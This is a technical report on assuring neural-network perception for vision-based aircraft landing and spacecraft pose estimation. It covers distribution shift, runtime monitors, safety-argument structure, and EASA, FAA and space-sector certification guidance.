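# Assuring learned perception in aircraft, spacecraft and other safety-critical autonomous systems when operating conditions change

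## What has to be assured, and why testing before deployment is not enough

Learned perception uses a component trained from data, now almost always a neural network, to estimate things such as a runway's location or a satellite's orientation from sensor signals, usually camera images. Developers of aircraft, spacecraft and road vehicles use it where nobody can write the rules by hand. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a driverless car, which has to find pedestrians in ordinary colour images and has no other method for doing so.

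Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers set out the justification in a safety argument, or safety case, which is a structured set of claims, evidence and assumptions that others can check. For conventional aircraft software, they gather most of the evidence before the aircraft enters service. This is harder for learned perception, because a network can do well on every image in its test set but badly on images from a foggier day or an older camera.

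In both systems below, the network only estimates where something is, and conventional software acts on the estimate. This report does not cover learned flight control, a separate problem in which a network itself moves the control surfaces or fires the thrusters.

### From image to guidance

The aircraft example is vision-based landing. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) presents it as a backup for when GPS or the airport's instrument landing system, which guides aircraft by radio, degrades or drops out. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, have a future with one pilot on board in mind, who may not manage every landing task alone. In the notional design of Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*,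 one image goes through roughly these steps:

1. A camera on the aircraft photographs the scene ahead.
2. A neural network finds the runway and outputs the pixel positions of its four corners, with an uncertainty.
3. A geometric solver compares those positions with the known shape of the runway and computes the pose, meaning the camera's position and orientation relative to the runway.
4. A tracker follows the corners from frame to frame to steady the estimate, and a health monitor checks for low confidence, impossible geometry and sudden jumps.
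5. The guidance system compares the result with GPS and the instrument landing system, and the flight controls steer.

Only step 2 involves learning, but small errors there grow in later steps. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, note that a runway may span fewer than ten pixels from several kilometres away, and that corner errors above two pixels can shift the estimated pose by hundreds of metres, mostly along the flight path.

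A rough calculation gives a similar result. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), an open dataset of simulated approaches, uses images 1,024 pixels wide, and its sample scenario sets a 60° field of view, which gives a focal length of about 887 pixels. A runway 45 m wide and 6,000 m away then spans 45 × 887 / 6,000 ≈ 6.7 pixels. If the network places one corner a pixel too far out, the runway appears to span 7.7 pixels, and a solver working from width alone would put the aircraft about 5,200 m away. A real solver does better because it also uses the runway's length, but it is sensitive to the same kind of error.

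The spacecraft example is a close approach to a satellite that has no docking markers or radio link and may be tumbling. Park and D'Amico (2022), in *Adaptive Neural Network-based Unscented Kalman Filter for Robust Pose Tracking*, built such a chain for Tango, a small satellite from the PRISMA mission. For each image, the network outputs the pixel positions of preselected points on Tango and a direct estimate of the pose. Both go into a Kalman filter, which predicts the next pose from the dynamics of the two spacecraft, corrects the prediction with each new measurement, and discards measurements too far from the prediction. The approaching spacecraft plans its manoeuvres from the filter's output.

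Nobody has thousands of labelled photographs of Tango in orbit, so Park and D'Amico trained the network on rendered images and tested it on laboratory photographs of a half-scale model. On the harder of two simulated trajectories, the mean rotation error was 2.4° on rendered images and 17.2° on the photographs. With the filter in the loop, the error settled below 2°. A safety argument based on the network's error alone would therefore be too pessimistic here, and could be too optimistic elsewhere. The filter discards stray measurements because they disagree with its prediction, which presumably helps much less when the network repeats the same error over many consecutive frames, or is wrong on the first frame, which Park and D'Amico use to initialise the filter.

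### Where tracing from requirement to code breaks off

Under DO-178C, the main software standard in civil aviation, developers link each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests of that code and the test results. They also trace the code back to the requirements to ensure that all of it has a purpose. Durand and colleagues explain why a neural network does not fit this process. In a conventional Kalman filter, an engineer can say which requirement or piece of physics a given parameter comes from. A runway detector may have millions of parameters, whose values are set by training on examples, and different subsets of them matter for different images. None of these parameters can be traced to a requirement such as "locate the corners to within two pixels". Engineers would have to trace the training data instead, and much of regulators' newer guidance focuses on that data.

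That leaves testing on images held back from training. Such tests are necessary, but Valentin and colleagues point out that DO-178C itself warns that testing cannot show the absence of errors. They add that with neural networks, a good test score may not show whether the model has learned runway geometry or depends on some coincidence in the dataset.

Showing through flight tests that failures are rare enough also takes a very large number of flights. In their worked example, Durand and colleagues allow the runway detector a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per approach. If a system has no failures in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure probability is about 3/*n*, so demonstrating that figure in flight would take about 30,000 approaches without a failure. Their real-world test set has 3,488 images from nine flights. They reasonably use simulated approaches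 to estimate the probability, but the accuracy of that estimate depends on the simulator and on the forecast of the conditions the aircraft will meet.

Developers can freeze a model so that its parameters do not change in operation and only an approved new version replaces it, but the operating conditions can still change. Durand and colleagues rule out learning in flight because the aircraft would then be running a model that nobody had verified. Changing a model's outputs, even on the ground, may require renewed certification, which is partly why *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) adds uncertainty estimates to a runway model without changing its existing outputs.

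### How the conditions change

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions under which a learned component is designed to work. Bougacha and colleagues define an ODD that covers approaches from 6,000 m to 280 m before the runway threshold, within 3° either side of the centreline, in good weather. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a component receives in operation and the data it was trained on. It can happen inside the ODD, if the training images cover the domain unevenly, or when the vehicle leaves the ODD. The kinds of shift are worth separating because they need different remedies.

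A change in appearance alters how a scene looks without changing the scene itself. For the aircraft, fog can cause this. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) found that a small runway detector was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 simulated images, and on 29.3% of the same images with dense synthetic fog added. For the spacecraft, the Earth can drift into the background or the Sun can cause lens flare. In *Data Lifecycle Management in Evolving Input Distributions for Learning-based Aerospace Applications*, Banerjee, Sharma and colleagues (2022) trained a pose network on 300 images of a satellite against black space, then tested it on images with the Earth in the background and images with lens flare. Retraining the network on examples of these images reduced its errors on them.

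Changed content means that something different is in the picture. The first version of the LARD dataset covered only airports with a single runway, but Bougacha and colleagues report that airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic. A detector trained on that version would be shown parallel runways for the first time in service. In spacecraft, a network built around fixed points on one satellite has no correct output for a point on a panel that has broken off. Cleaning up the image or switching to a backup sensor can help with changed appearance, but Ferreira and colleagues observe that neither helps when familiar objects take an unfamiliar form.

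Sensor ageing also changes how the image looks, but unlike fog, which clears, it stays with the vehicle and gets worse as dead pixels accumulate. In the aircraft case, Dario and colleagues used random noise to represent camera faults. The mildest level raised the share of wrong answers to 31.9%, and the strongest raised it to 81.6%. For the satellite, Banerjee and colleagues increased the number of degraded pixels over a simulated mission, up to a tenth of the image.

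A camera can still encounter conditions that the ODD excludes. The ODD of Dario and colleagues excludes fog, but their automatic check compares only the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach, so a foggy image passes the check.

### Unlike the training data, or wrong

A model can give an acceptable answer on an input unlike its training data and an unacceptable one on an input that resembles it. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines two kinds of input. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike those on which the model was trained. An out-of-model-scope (OMS) input is one on which this particular model gives an unacceptable answer. Deciding whether a pose estimate is unacceptable requires a tolerance that fits the task, because an error of 5° may be acceptable at long range and far too large at docking.

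A perception system may fail on very few images even when all of them come from a different source than its training data. Church and Nikolian (2026), in *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation*, trained only on renderings of the Tango satellite and tested on 9,531 photographs of a laboratory model. Their best system failed on 13. They supplied the correct crop around the satellite, so this count excludes errors in finding it. The images it failed on are often nearly black or washed out by glare. Many of the wrong poses are mirror images of the true pose, because Tango is almost symmetrical. Most of these mirrored poses come with a plausible distance, so checking for implausible distances would not detect them.

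The runway experiment has both mismatches in it. Dario and colleagues added a simple OOD monitor, which rejects an image if its brightness, colour saturation, entropy or amount of edges falls outside the range usual in training. In the densest fog the images divide like this:

| Share of all foggy images | Monitor accepts | Monitor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Detector right | 4.1% | 66.6% |
| Detector wrong | 1.2% | 28.1% |

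The monitor lets very few errors through because it rejects 94.7% of the images. The detector was correct on about 70% of the rejected images.

On the ordinary images, the ODD check and the OOD monitor have the opposite problem of rejecting too many. Together they accept 65.1% of the images, and the detector is wrong on 19.5% of those, compared with 20.2% of the whole set. Rejecting about a third of the images therefore barely lowered the error rate. These results are partly due to the small detector, the crude OOD monitor and the strict scoring, under which a predicted box is wrong unless its overlap with the true one is at least 70% of their combined area. A better OOD monitor would probably do better in fog.

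Even a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would not catch all of a network's errors. Guérin and colleagues simulated one on standard image-classification datasets. In the most favourable case, where the unfamiliar images show classes of object that the network cannot name, the detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most trials, because those errors occurred on familiar-looking images. The researchers also question whether images can be sharply divided into those like the training data and those unlike it. When they brightened test images moderately, accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, and it is not obvious whether such images should count as unlike the training data.

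Valentin and colleagues use "out-of-model-scope" differently, for inputs in which the model fails to pick up enough features relevant to the task. That failure can cause a wrong answer, but a safety argument needs Guérin and colleagues' sense, which covers the wrong answer itself, because a wrong position is what can hurt someone.

### The monitoring claim and the maintenance claim

If testing cannot cover every condition the camera will operate in, the safety argument has to depend on what happens after deployment. A runtime monitor checks inputs, internal states or outputs during operation and can reject an output or raise an alarm. It needs a fallback, which is an action or simpler system used when the learned component is not trusted. For example, the aircraft could abandon the landing and go around, and the spacecraft could back away to a safe distance.

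The monitoring claim is that such monitors catch the failures that testing missed. This assumes that future failures will resemble the ones used to test the monitor. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) states that no representative dataset of out-of-scope situations exists, so developers can measure a monitor's false alarms but not what fraction of those situations it detects. Detection is easier to quantify for simple checks. In the paper's example, a component designed for German roads is outside Germany in half of all out-of-scope cases, and a location check catches 99% of those. The developer can then claim to detect 49.5% of all out-of-scope cases, but can claim nothing about the rest.

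The maintenance claim is that collecting data in service, watching for degradation and retraining when needed keep the old evidence valid as conditions drift. This assumes that someone can find out soon enough whether the model's answers in service were right. An aircraft landing with working GPS gets a reference position on every approach. A spacecraft closing on a silent satellite has no such reference, and Banerjee and colleagues list the obstacles to getting one: limited storage on board, narrow windows for sending data down, and costly human labelling. Their own experiment, however, supplied the true pose straight after each batch of images.

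Retraining also weakens the evidence for the monitoring claim. Guérin and colleagues define a model's scope relative to that one model, so a retrained network will probably fail on different inputs, and a monitor that caught the old network's errors has not yet been shown to catch the new one's.

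## Writing the safety argument and meeting regulators' requirements

The monitoring claim and the maintenance claim are parts of a larger safety argument. Its author also has to show that the detector is accurate enough while the aircraft stays inside its ODD, and that the fallback is safe. For a runway detector that serves as a backup landing aid, the top claim is that an approach flown on its position estimates is acceptably safe. Four claims support it:

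- Perception claim: inside the ODD, the position that reaches the guidance system is within tolerance.
- Monitoring claim: if the aircraft leaves the ODD, or the position is wrong, an alarm comes in time.
- Fallback claim: after an alarm, what the aircraft does next is safe.
- Maintenance claim: the other claims stay true over the detector's service life.

Under this argument an approach can go wrong in two ways. Either the position is wrong and no alarm comes in time, or an alarm comes and the fallback fails. So:

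P(unsafe approach) ≤ P(wrong position and no timely alarm) + P(alarm and fallback fails)

The last term includes false alarms, because an unnecessary go-around carries the same risks as a necessary one. The maintenance claim keeps the estimates of the terms valid but adds no term of its own.

### What each claim rests on

For each claim, it helps to list the evidence, the assumption that connects the evidence to the claim, and the claim's defeaters. A defeater is a specific reason the claim could be false even though the evidence is sound.

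The evidence for the perception claim comes mostly from tests on held-out images, simulated approaches run through the solver and tracker as well as the network, and a smaller number of real flights. The developer assumes that the test approaches resemble the ones the aircraft will fly, in roughly the same proportions. An airport with an unfamiliar layout could defeat the claim, as could an error that repeats over many frames, because the tracker would follow it.

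The monitoring claim has to cover timely detection of both departures from the ODD and the detector's errors inside it. Such errors occurred on about a fifth of the ordinary images in Dario and colleagues' runway experiment. The evidence is the share of failures that raise an alarm and the delay before the alarm, measured on failures that the monitor's designers did not use for tuning. The delay matters because an aircraft at 70 m/s flies the whole LARD 2.0 approach, from 6,000 m to 280 m before the threshold, in about 82 seconds. If the monitor takes 3 seconds to confirm a fault, the aircraft travels 210 m in that time.

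The monitoring claim can also be circular. The monitor needs the aircraft's position to check that the aircraft is inside the permitted approach. If the detector is in use because GPS has dropped out, and the monitor takes the position from the detector, a wrong position can pass the check. Inertial sensors could supply an independent position for a while, but the safety argument would then have to account for their drift.

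Performance data, simulator trials and flight tests can all support the fallback claim for an aircraft, because a go-around is a routine manoeuvre that does not need the network. The claim is weakest after the go-around, because the aircraft still has to land and was relying on a backup because its usual aids had failed. The developer is assuming that the aircraft has enough fuel to reach an airport with working radio aids, or with weather clear enough for a crew to land by eye. Fog over the whole region would defeat that assumption, as would a monitor that rejects the next approach for the same reason as the last one.

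To support the maintenance claim, an operator can run the detector in the background on ordinary approaches and compare its position estimates with GPS. This assumes that ordinary approaches are informative about emergency ones, which is mostly reasonable because losing GPS does not change what the camera records. But an emergency may take the aircraft to an airport that the fleet rarely visits, and the logs will contain little data from there. Replacing the camera with a different model could invalidate the claim immediately, and gradual ageing of the camera could invalidate it without anyone noticing.

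### AMLAS

Developers can start such a structure from the argument patterns in AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. These patterns are templates with blanks for the details of a particular system. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the method on a road-sign detector. The patterns use Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing safety arguments. Each claim is a goal, which developers split into smaller goals until evidence can support each one directly. Assumptions and context appear beside the goals they affect.

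The method has six stages, which developers carry out alongside the development work. For the runway detector they would go roughly like this:

1. Scope the argument: state what the detector does in the aircraft, where it operates and which hazards it can contribute to.
2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements on the network, and show that the two are equivalent.
3. Set requirements for the training, validation and test data, and show that the data meet them.
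4. Justify how the developers built and trained the model.
5. Verify the model on inputs that were not in the training data.
6. Show that the detector still meets the system's requirements once it is installed in the aircraft.

After a failure at one stage, the developer returns to earlier ones. For example, if verification shows that the detector misses runways in low sun, the developer may need to add a robustness requirement and then collect more images taken in low sun.

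Stage 2 is easy to underrate. Suppose the system requirement limits the error in distance to the runway, and the developer translates it into "each corner within one pixel". With the camera and the width-only calculation from the previous section, a one-pixel error shifts the estimated distance by about 800 m at 6,000 m, about 24 m at 1,000 m (where the runway spans 39.9 pixels) and about 2 m at 280 m. The requirement therefore has to vary with range, because no single pixel tolerance is equivalent to a single distance tolerance. An average pixel error over the whole approach is even less useful.

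Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous, which is a reason to state the conditions of use in the pattern. In their road example, a detector correctly reads a sign that applies only to vehicles leaving the motorway. If the car responds by stopping on the main carriageway, it may cause an accident. An argument about reading signs accurately would not address this hazard. The method also covers only the learned component. Stages 2 to 5 can support the perception claim, and stage 6 can support part of the monitoring claim, but the fallback claim needs ordinary system safety engineering.

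### Overarching Properties and the GE runway study

AMLAS follows the development process. The Overarching Properties approach starts from the product, and asks its developers to show that it has three properties, whatever process they used. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA are considering this as the basis of an alternative route to approval for software that existing standards cannot cover. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a study by GE for the FAA, applied it to a hypothetical system that takes over where the runway detector stops. After touchdown, it steers the aircraft's nose towards the runway centreline. The properties are:

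- Intent: the behaviour that the developers have defined is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour that people want.
- Correctness: the implementation is correct with respect to that definition, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the definition does not require has no unacceptable impact.

The system has three cameras, on the nose and both wings. Each feeds its own perception unit, which consists of an input filter and a neural network. The filter blocks images unlike the training data, and the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading relative to the runway. A flight management system combines the three results and commands the autopilot. The researchers assumed design assurance level A, the strictest level, because a failure could be catastrophic.

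The hazard assessment works downwards from the aircraft:

| Level | Failure conditions |
|---|---|
| Whole system | Loss of steering; incorrect steering |
| Perception units together | No correction data from any unit; hazardously misleading data from the combined set |
| One network | Wrong output on a distorted image; no output because the filter blocked an unfamiliar image |

Paul and colleagues class loss of steering and incorrect steering on the runway as equally catastrophic. During the approach, rejecting a doubtful image can lead to a go-around, but on the runway, a filter that rejects the images from all three cameras replaces incorrect steering with loss of steering. A monitor that strengthens the safety argument for one system may therefore do little for a very similar one.

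Innocuity is the hard property to show for a neural network, because nobody can point to the parts of a network that don't trace to any requirement. The GE argument instead lists every behaviour of the component that could contribute to an unacceptable outcome, including ordinary mistakes on ordinary images, and requires a mitigation for each, either in the component or downstream of it. The researchers concede in a footnote that it is hard to prove such a list complete. This is probably the weakest part of the argument, because people worry about neural networks failing in ways that nobody listed.

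To mitigate distorted images, the training data must include all known, non-adversarial variations that could affect the output. The three units are the mitigation for wrong network outputs, and the flight management system must announce a failure when all three disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

The requirement can't be judged without the length of a cycle, which the study does not give. An aircraft rolling at 50 m/s with its heading 2° off drifts sideways at about 1.7 m/s. If the system runs ten cycles a second, the announcement comes after about 1.7 m of drift. At one cycle a second, the rate at which the training images were recorded, it comes after about 17 m, and the edge of a 45 m wide runway is only 22.5 m from the centreline. The announcement also doesn't steer the aircraft, so the version with no human to take over needs something else to do that.

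Redundancy also helps only when the units fail independently. If each network is wrong on 1 image in 1,000 and the errors are independent, all three are wrong together about once in a billion images. If 1 error in 20 affects all three at once, for example because of wet tarmac or low sun, they are wrong together about once in 20,000. If those errors are in the same direction, the networks agree and there is no announcement. Under the requirement as written, there would also be no announcement when two units agree on a wrong answer and the third is right.

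The network is an existing research model that shrinks each picture to 8 × 16 grey pixels. It was trained on 179,327 simulated images from a single runway, all taken from the right wing, so there is no evidence yet for the other two cameras. On test images, its mean squared loss was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the morning, in the afternoon and under overcast skies, but 15.7 at night. The loss combines position and heading errors, so it cannot be converted to metres. Paul and colleagues take this as a sign that the model generalises across lighting conditions. That is fair in comparison with a model trained only on afternoon images, which had a loss of 68.9 at night. But someone writing the perception claim would more likely exclude night from the ODD or argue for it separately.

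The example requirements also show why an Intent argument is needed. A network could satisfy every one of them and still not do what the aircraft needs, and testing against the requirements would not reveal this. The listed system requirement covers the angle between the aircraft and the runway centreline "during approach and landing phases". It omits the distance from the centreline, although the steering depends on it, and includes the approach, although the system is meant for use after touchdown. It also sets no accuracy. The researchers call their requirements notional, so these are not faults in a real design.

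Paul and colleagues test the structure of an argument but do not gather the evidence it needs. They leave open how to define an abnormal image precisely enough to build the filter, how to assign a failure probability to a network as engineers do for ordinary sensors, and how to detect a network's failures reliably at runtime.

### Confidence that changes during operation

The GE approach is mainly for use at design time, as its developers acknowledge. Some researchers want to keep updating the safety argument while the system runs. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, estimate the probability that a property of the whole system holds, such as a taxiing aircraft staying close enough to the centreline. They propose updating this probability during operation to guide decisions about risk. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence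 Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, start with a proof that a system is safe if certain assumptions hold. During operation, a separate monitor for each assumption estimates the probability that the assumption currently holds, and a formula combines these probabilities into a measure of confidence in the proof.

The probability that all of a proof's assumptions hold depends on how those assumptions are related. Suppose a proof needs ten assumptions and the monitor for each one reports a 0.95 probability that it holds. If the assumptions are independent, the probability that all ten hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If nobody knows how they are related, it could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95. A system that slows down or hands over control below 0.7 would do so if its designers assumed independence, but not if they used the upper limit of 0.95. The individual probabilities also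 have to be calibrated, meaning that assumptions rated at 0.95 hold 95% of the time. Calibration uses data from conditions already recorded, so it shares the main weakness of the monitoring claim.

There is a good case for updating the safety argument only between missions, because consecutive frames are not independent trials. A detector that gets every image right during an 82-second approach has succeeded on one approach, at one airport, in one kind of light. At ten frames a second, the approach gives 820 images, and treating them as independent under the 3/*n* rule from the previous section would wrongly put the detector's failure probability below 0.4%. If confidence rises during the flight on such evidence, it may be highest just before the aircraft flies into fog. After the flight, engineers can compare the estimates with a reference, count the approach as one trial and have someone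 independent review the change to the argument.

An aircraft can still use a probability in flight. A fixed rule such as "go around if the score falls below the threshold" is a monitor, and developers can test it beforehand like any other. The objection is to letting the aircraft relax the rule by itself. A spacecraft that makes a single long approach may have no period between missions. The nearest equivalent is probably a planned hold, during which controllers on the ground review the data before allowing the next step.

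### What EASA asks for

European guidance puts more weight on the period after approval. Issue 2 of the AI Concept Paper (2024) from EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, sets out the agency's expectations for AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works together with them under their oversight (Level 2). A runway detector that feeds an autopilot while a pilot watches would probably be Level 2. One used to land the aircraft after the pilot has collapsed is closer to Level 3, advanced automation, which Issue 2 does not cover.

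Under objective SA-01, EASA asks for a safety assessment that covers issues specific to machine learning. Its suggested ways of meeting the objective distinguish the operational domain of the whole system from the narrower ODD of its learned part. The developer is expected to detect inputs outside either domain, keep the function working when an input is outside only the ODD, and bring the system to safe operation when it is outside the operational domain. For the runway detector, a tracker could keep the function working through a second of glare, and a go-around in fog would be an example of safe operation. EASA accepts that monitoring these limits is much harder for images than for a few numerical inputs, and suggests an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. On the evidence in the previous section, such a detector would support only part of the monitoring claim.

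For errors inside the ODD, EASA wants performance figures that conservatively estimate how often each kind of failure occurs. A developer may start from the error on the data used in development and add a margin for the generalisation gap, the expected difference between that error and the error on new data. EASA notes that such figures are averages, which can hide high error rates in some conditions. If a detector fails on 0.1% of images in clear air and 9.1% in haze, and a tenth of the images are hazy, the average is 1%. EASA therefore asks developers to find the regions of the ODD where errors are high, and to restrict the system or change its design there. If a design relies on redundant units, EASA also asks developers to check that the units' errors are uncorrelated. The three cameras in the GE example would need this evidence.

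Two further objectives cover monitoring the system in service. Under SA-02, the developer identifies before approval which data the system must record to show that the design assumptions still hold and to reveal any loss of safety margin. Under SA-03, the developer sets the metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance. For the runway detector, the record might include its corner positions and uncertainties, the monitor's scores and decisions, the GPS position, the airport, the light and a sample of the images. The other data could show that errors had grown at one airport, but an engineer would need the images to see why. EASA suggests repeating the original safety analysis with the in-service data, so that monitoring leads to a revised safety case.

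Issue 2 also limits how critical the learned part may be. EASA will initially accept no machine learning items at assurance levels A or B, which apply to functions whose failure would be catastrophic or hazardous. This would exclude the GE system, and presumably any runway detector whose undetected errors could by themselves cause an aircraft to fly into the ground. Developers would have to add an independent check or keep the detector advisory. Dubois reports in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the first application might be runway overrun alerting, followed by traffic detection. Both are advisory, since they warn the crew but do not control the aircraft.

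None of this is a binding rule on AI. Issue 2 describes itself as neither definitive nor detailed guidance, although EASA can refer to it in project-specific documents agreed with an applicant. The general airworthiness rules in Part 21 are binding, and they require the holder of an aircraft design to collect and analyse data on problems in service and to report potentially unsafe conditions, whether or not the aircraft uses a neural network. But they were not written for a component whose performance can degrade without anything breaking, and a slow rise in corner error may never look like a reportable event. SA-02 and SA-03 address that gap.

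Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 is the proposal that could turn the guidance into regulation. EASA drafted it in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and acceptable ways of meeting them. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation, but EASA's consultation list gives a closing date of 10 March 2026, four months after it opened. The proposal is general, and EASA plans a second one to apply it to individual areas of aviation. Until that happens, developers cannot tell exactly which obligations will apply to a camera on an aircraft. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that EASA had not yet responded to comments on the first proposal or issued the second.

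Proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper came out on 3 June 2026. According to EASA (2026), it extends the guidance to Level 3, including operations with no human present, and to further techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. It therefore matters most for the incapacitated-pilot case. The latest known position of each document is as follows:

| Document | Latest known status | Force |
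|---|---|---|
| Part 21 airworthiness rules | In force | Binding |
| EU AI Act | In force since 1 August 2024, with obligations phased in | Binding law; aviation requirements are to come through aviation rules |
| Concept Paper Issue 2 | Published in March 2024 | Guidance, which EASA can apply project by project |
| NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed on 10 March 2026; responses pending in September | Proposal |
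| Second AI proposal | Still to come in September 2026 | None yet |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 3 | Comments closed on 12 August 2026; still labelled "proposed" in September | Draft guidance |

*EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (Waller) shows this consolidation phase running until 2027. In the meantime, developers can probably expect questions like those EASA (2026) recommended to Asia-Pacific regulators, including how the organisation detects and manages degradation, data drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

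### The FAA's approach and the joint standard

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, calls EASA's approach "standards first" and the FAA's "applications first". The FAA uses its existing rules where it can and settles anything new in an issue paper, a document it agrees on with one applicant for one project. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets the direction but contains no detailed certification rules.

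The main example so far is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a small neural network in place of a heavier conventional calculation. Collins chose it because the risk was low. It is at level D, where failures have minor effects, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The company described the network and its ODD, the training data and process, and the test results, and the FAA accepted an agreed way of showing compliance. This shows that a neural network can get through the existing process, but it is only weak evidence about learned perception, because the network stands in for a known algorithm. Engineers can presumably calculate the right answer for as many inputs as they like, whereas nobody has a formula for the correct corner positions in a photograph.

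The two regulators also look for somewhat different evidence. EASA's central concept is learning assurance, which means planned activities that show developers have found and corrected errors in the data and the training. The FAA is more interested in the finished model. In meetings with industry, it has listed characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements and then measure, including the model's expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. For the runway detector, EASA would ask how the developers chose and checked their images of hazy approaches, while the FAA would ask how far the corners move when haze increases slightly. A developer who wants both approvals needs both kinds of evidence, and planning for that before collecting the data is much cheaper.

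In practice, both regulators begin with models frozen before they enter service and with less critical functions, and neither relaxes its requirements just because the network is a small part of a larger system. The GE study's level A design is research and, according to the study's title page, not FAA policy. Another FAA research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), covers work from September 2021 to September 2024. It assesses runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor and fallback limit what an untrusted component can do, and contingency management, or planning what the aircraft does when something fails. It concludes that safety-critical use needs new AI-specific standards and certification processes, as well as more research on real-time monitoring. On the FAA's side, research therefore supports the monitoring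 claim, and an industry standard, ASTM F3269, covers one established architecture, but there is no settled method of compliance for learned perception.

A joint standard, ED-324 / ARP6983, could bring the two approaches together. The European body EUROCAE and the American body SAE set up a committee in 2019 to write it. By August 2025, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee had published a statement of concerns and a taxonomy, but not the standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who stress that the text was still changing, describe a W-shaped development process. Aviation engineering usually follows a V, from requirements down to implementation and back up through testing. The new process has two Vs, the first for data, training and model verification, and the second for implementing the model on the aircraft's hardware. Between the two, the developer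 has to show that the model still performs as it did after training, because testing the software or the hardware alone cannot show this.

The first edition is to cover only levels C and D, since the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. Bezzecchi and colleagues gave mid-2026 as the planned date, but it isn't clear that the committee met it. EASA's survey of recent AI documents for its September 2026 conference paper does not mention the standard, so a developer should confirm its status before building a certification plan on it. Publication alone would not create a common route like the one for conventional software, which exists because the FAA and EASA both formally recognise DO-178C. Both agencies have reservations about the new standard. EASA worried that it would arrive too late for its rulemaking. The FAA is concerned that it concentrates on how developers build a model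 and not enough on how the deployed model performs, and a delay would not resolve that disagreement.

### Spacecraft, where the customer accepts the risk

No authority certifies robotic spacecraft the way EASA or the FAA certifies aircraft. The closest thing to a European guideline is the machine learning handbook ECSS-E-HB-40-02A (2024), published by the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), which writes the standards for European Space Agency projects. ECSS handbooks are advisory, so a customer who wants a supplier to follow one has to put it in the contract.

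The supplier presents its evidence at project reviews, and the customer's project management decides whether to accept the remaining risk. An agency may reasonably accept a one-in-fifty chance of losing a cheap demonstrator, a judgement that would be impossible in civil aviation, where passengers have no say in the design. But the customer also wants the mission to fly, so an independent reviewer matters more here than where a regulator already provides independent review.

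A close approach exposes others besides the customer to risk. If the other satellite has a different owner, that owner needs to agree to the risk of a collision, and the satellite's insurer may want a say in the decision. National licensing authorities look at debris and harm to third parties, and are unlikely to examine a pose network in detail. For approaches to a crewed station, the station's partners also run their own safety reviews.

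The four claims still apply to a spacecraft, with a retreat to a safe distance replacing the go-around. The lack of a regulator weakens the maintenance claim most, because nobody outside the project will insist on anything like SA-02 or SA-03, so the contract has to require it. The contract should specify how many images the spacecraft stores and sends down, who labels them and how quickly, and which result requires the operator to stop the next approach.

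## Stating the operating conditions and setting an error budget

Claims in a safety argument use phrases such as "inside the ODD" and "within tolerance". The developer has to state which conditions the detector must handle, and how often it may be wrong in those conditions, before anyone can collect evidence for these claims.

### Writing the ODD for a runway detector

Cappi and colleagues, in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, work through the task for the LARD dataset. They follow drafts of ED-324 / ARP6983, the joint standard, which EUROCAE still lists as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. The procedure runs from the aircraft to the image:

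1. Describe where the aircraft can be during an approach and how it can be oriented, using aviation standards and expert advice.
2. Decide what the network has to do, and exclude conditions that would make the task too hard.
3. Translate the remaining conditions into properties of the image.
4. Turn those properties into requirements on the data, and check the dataset against them.

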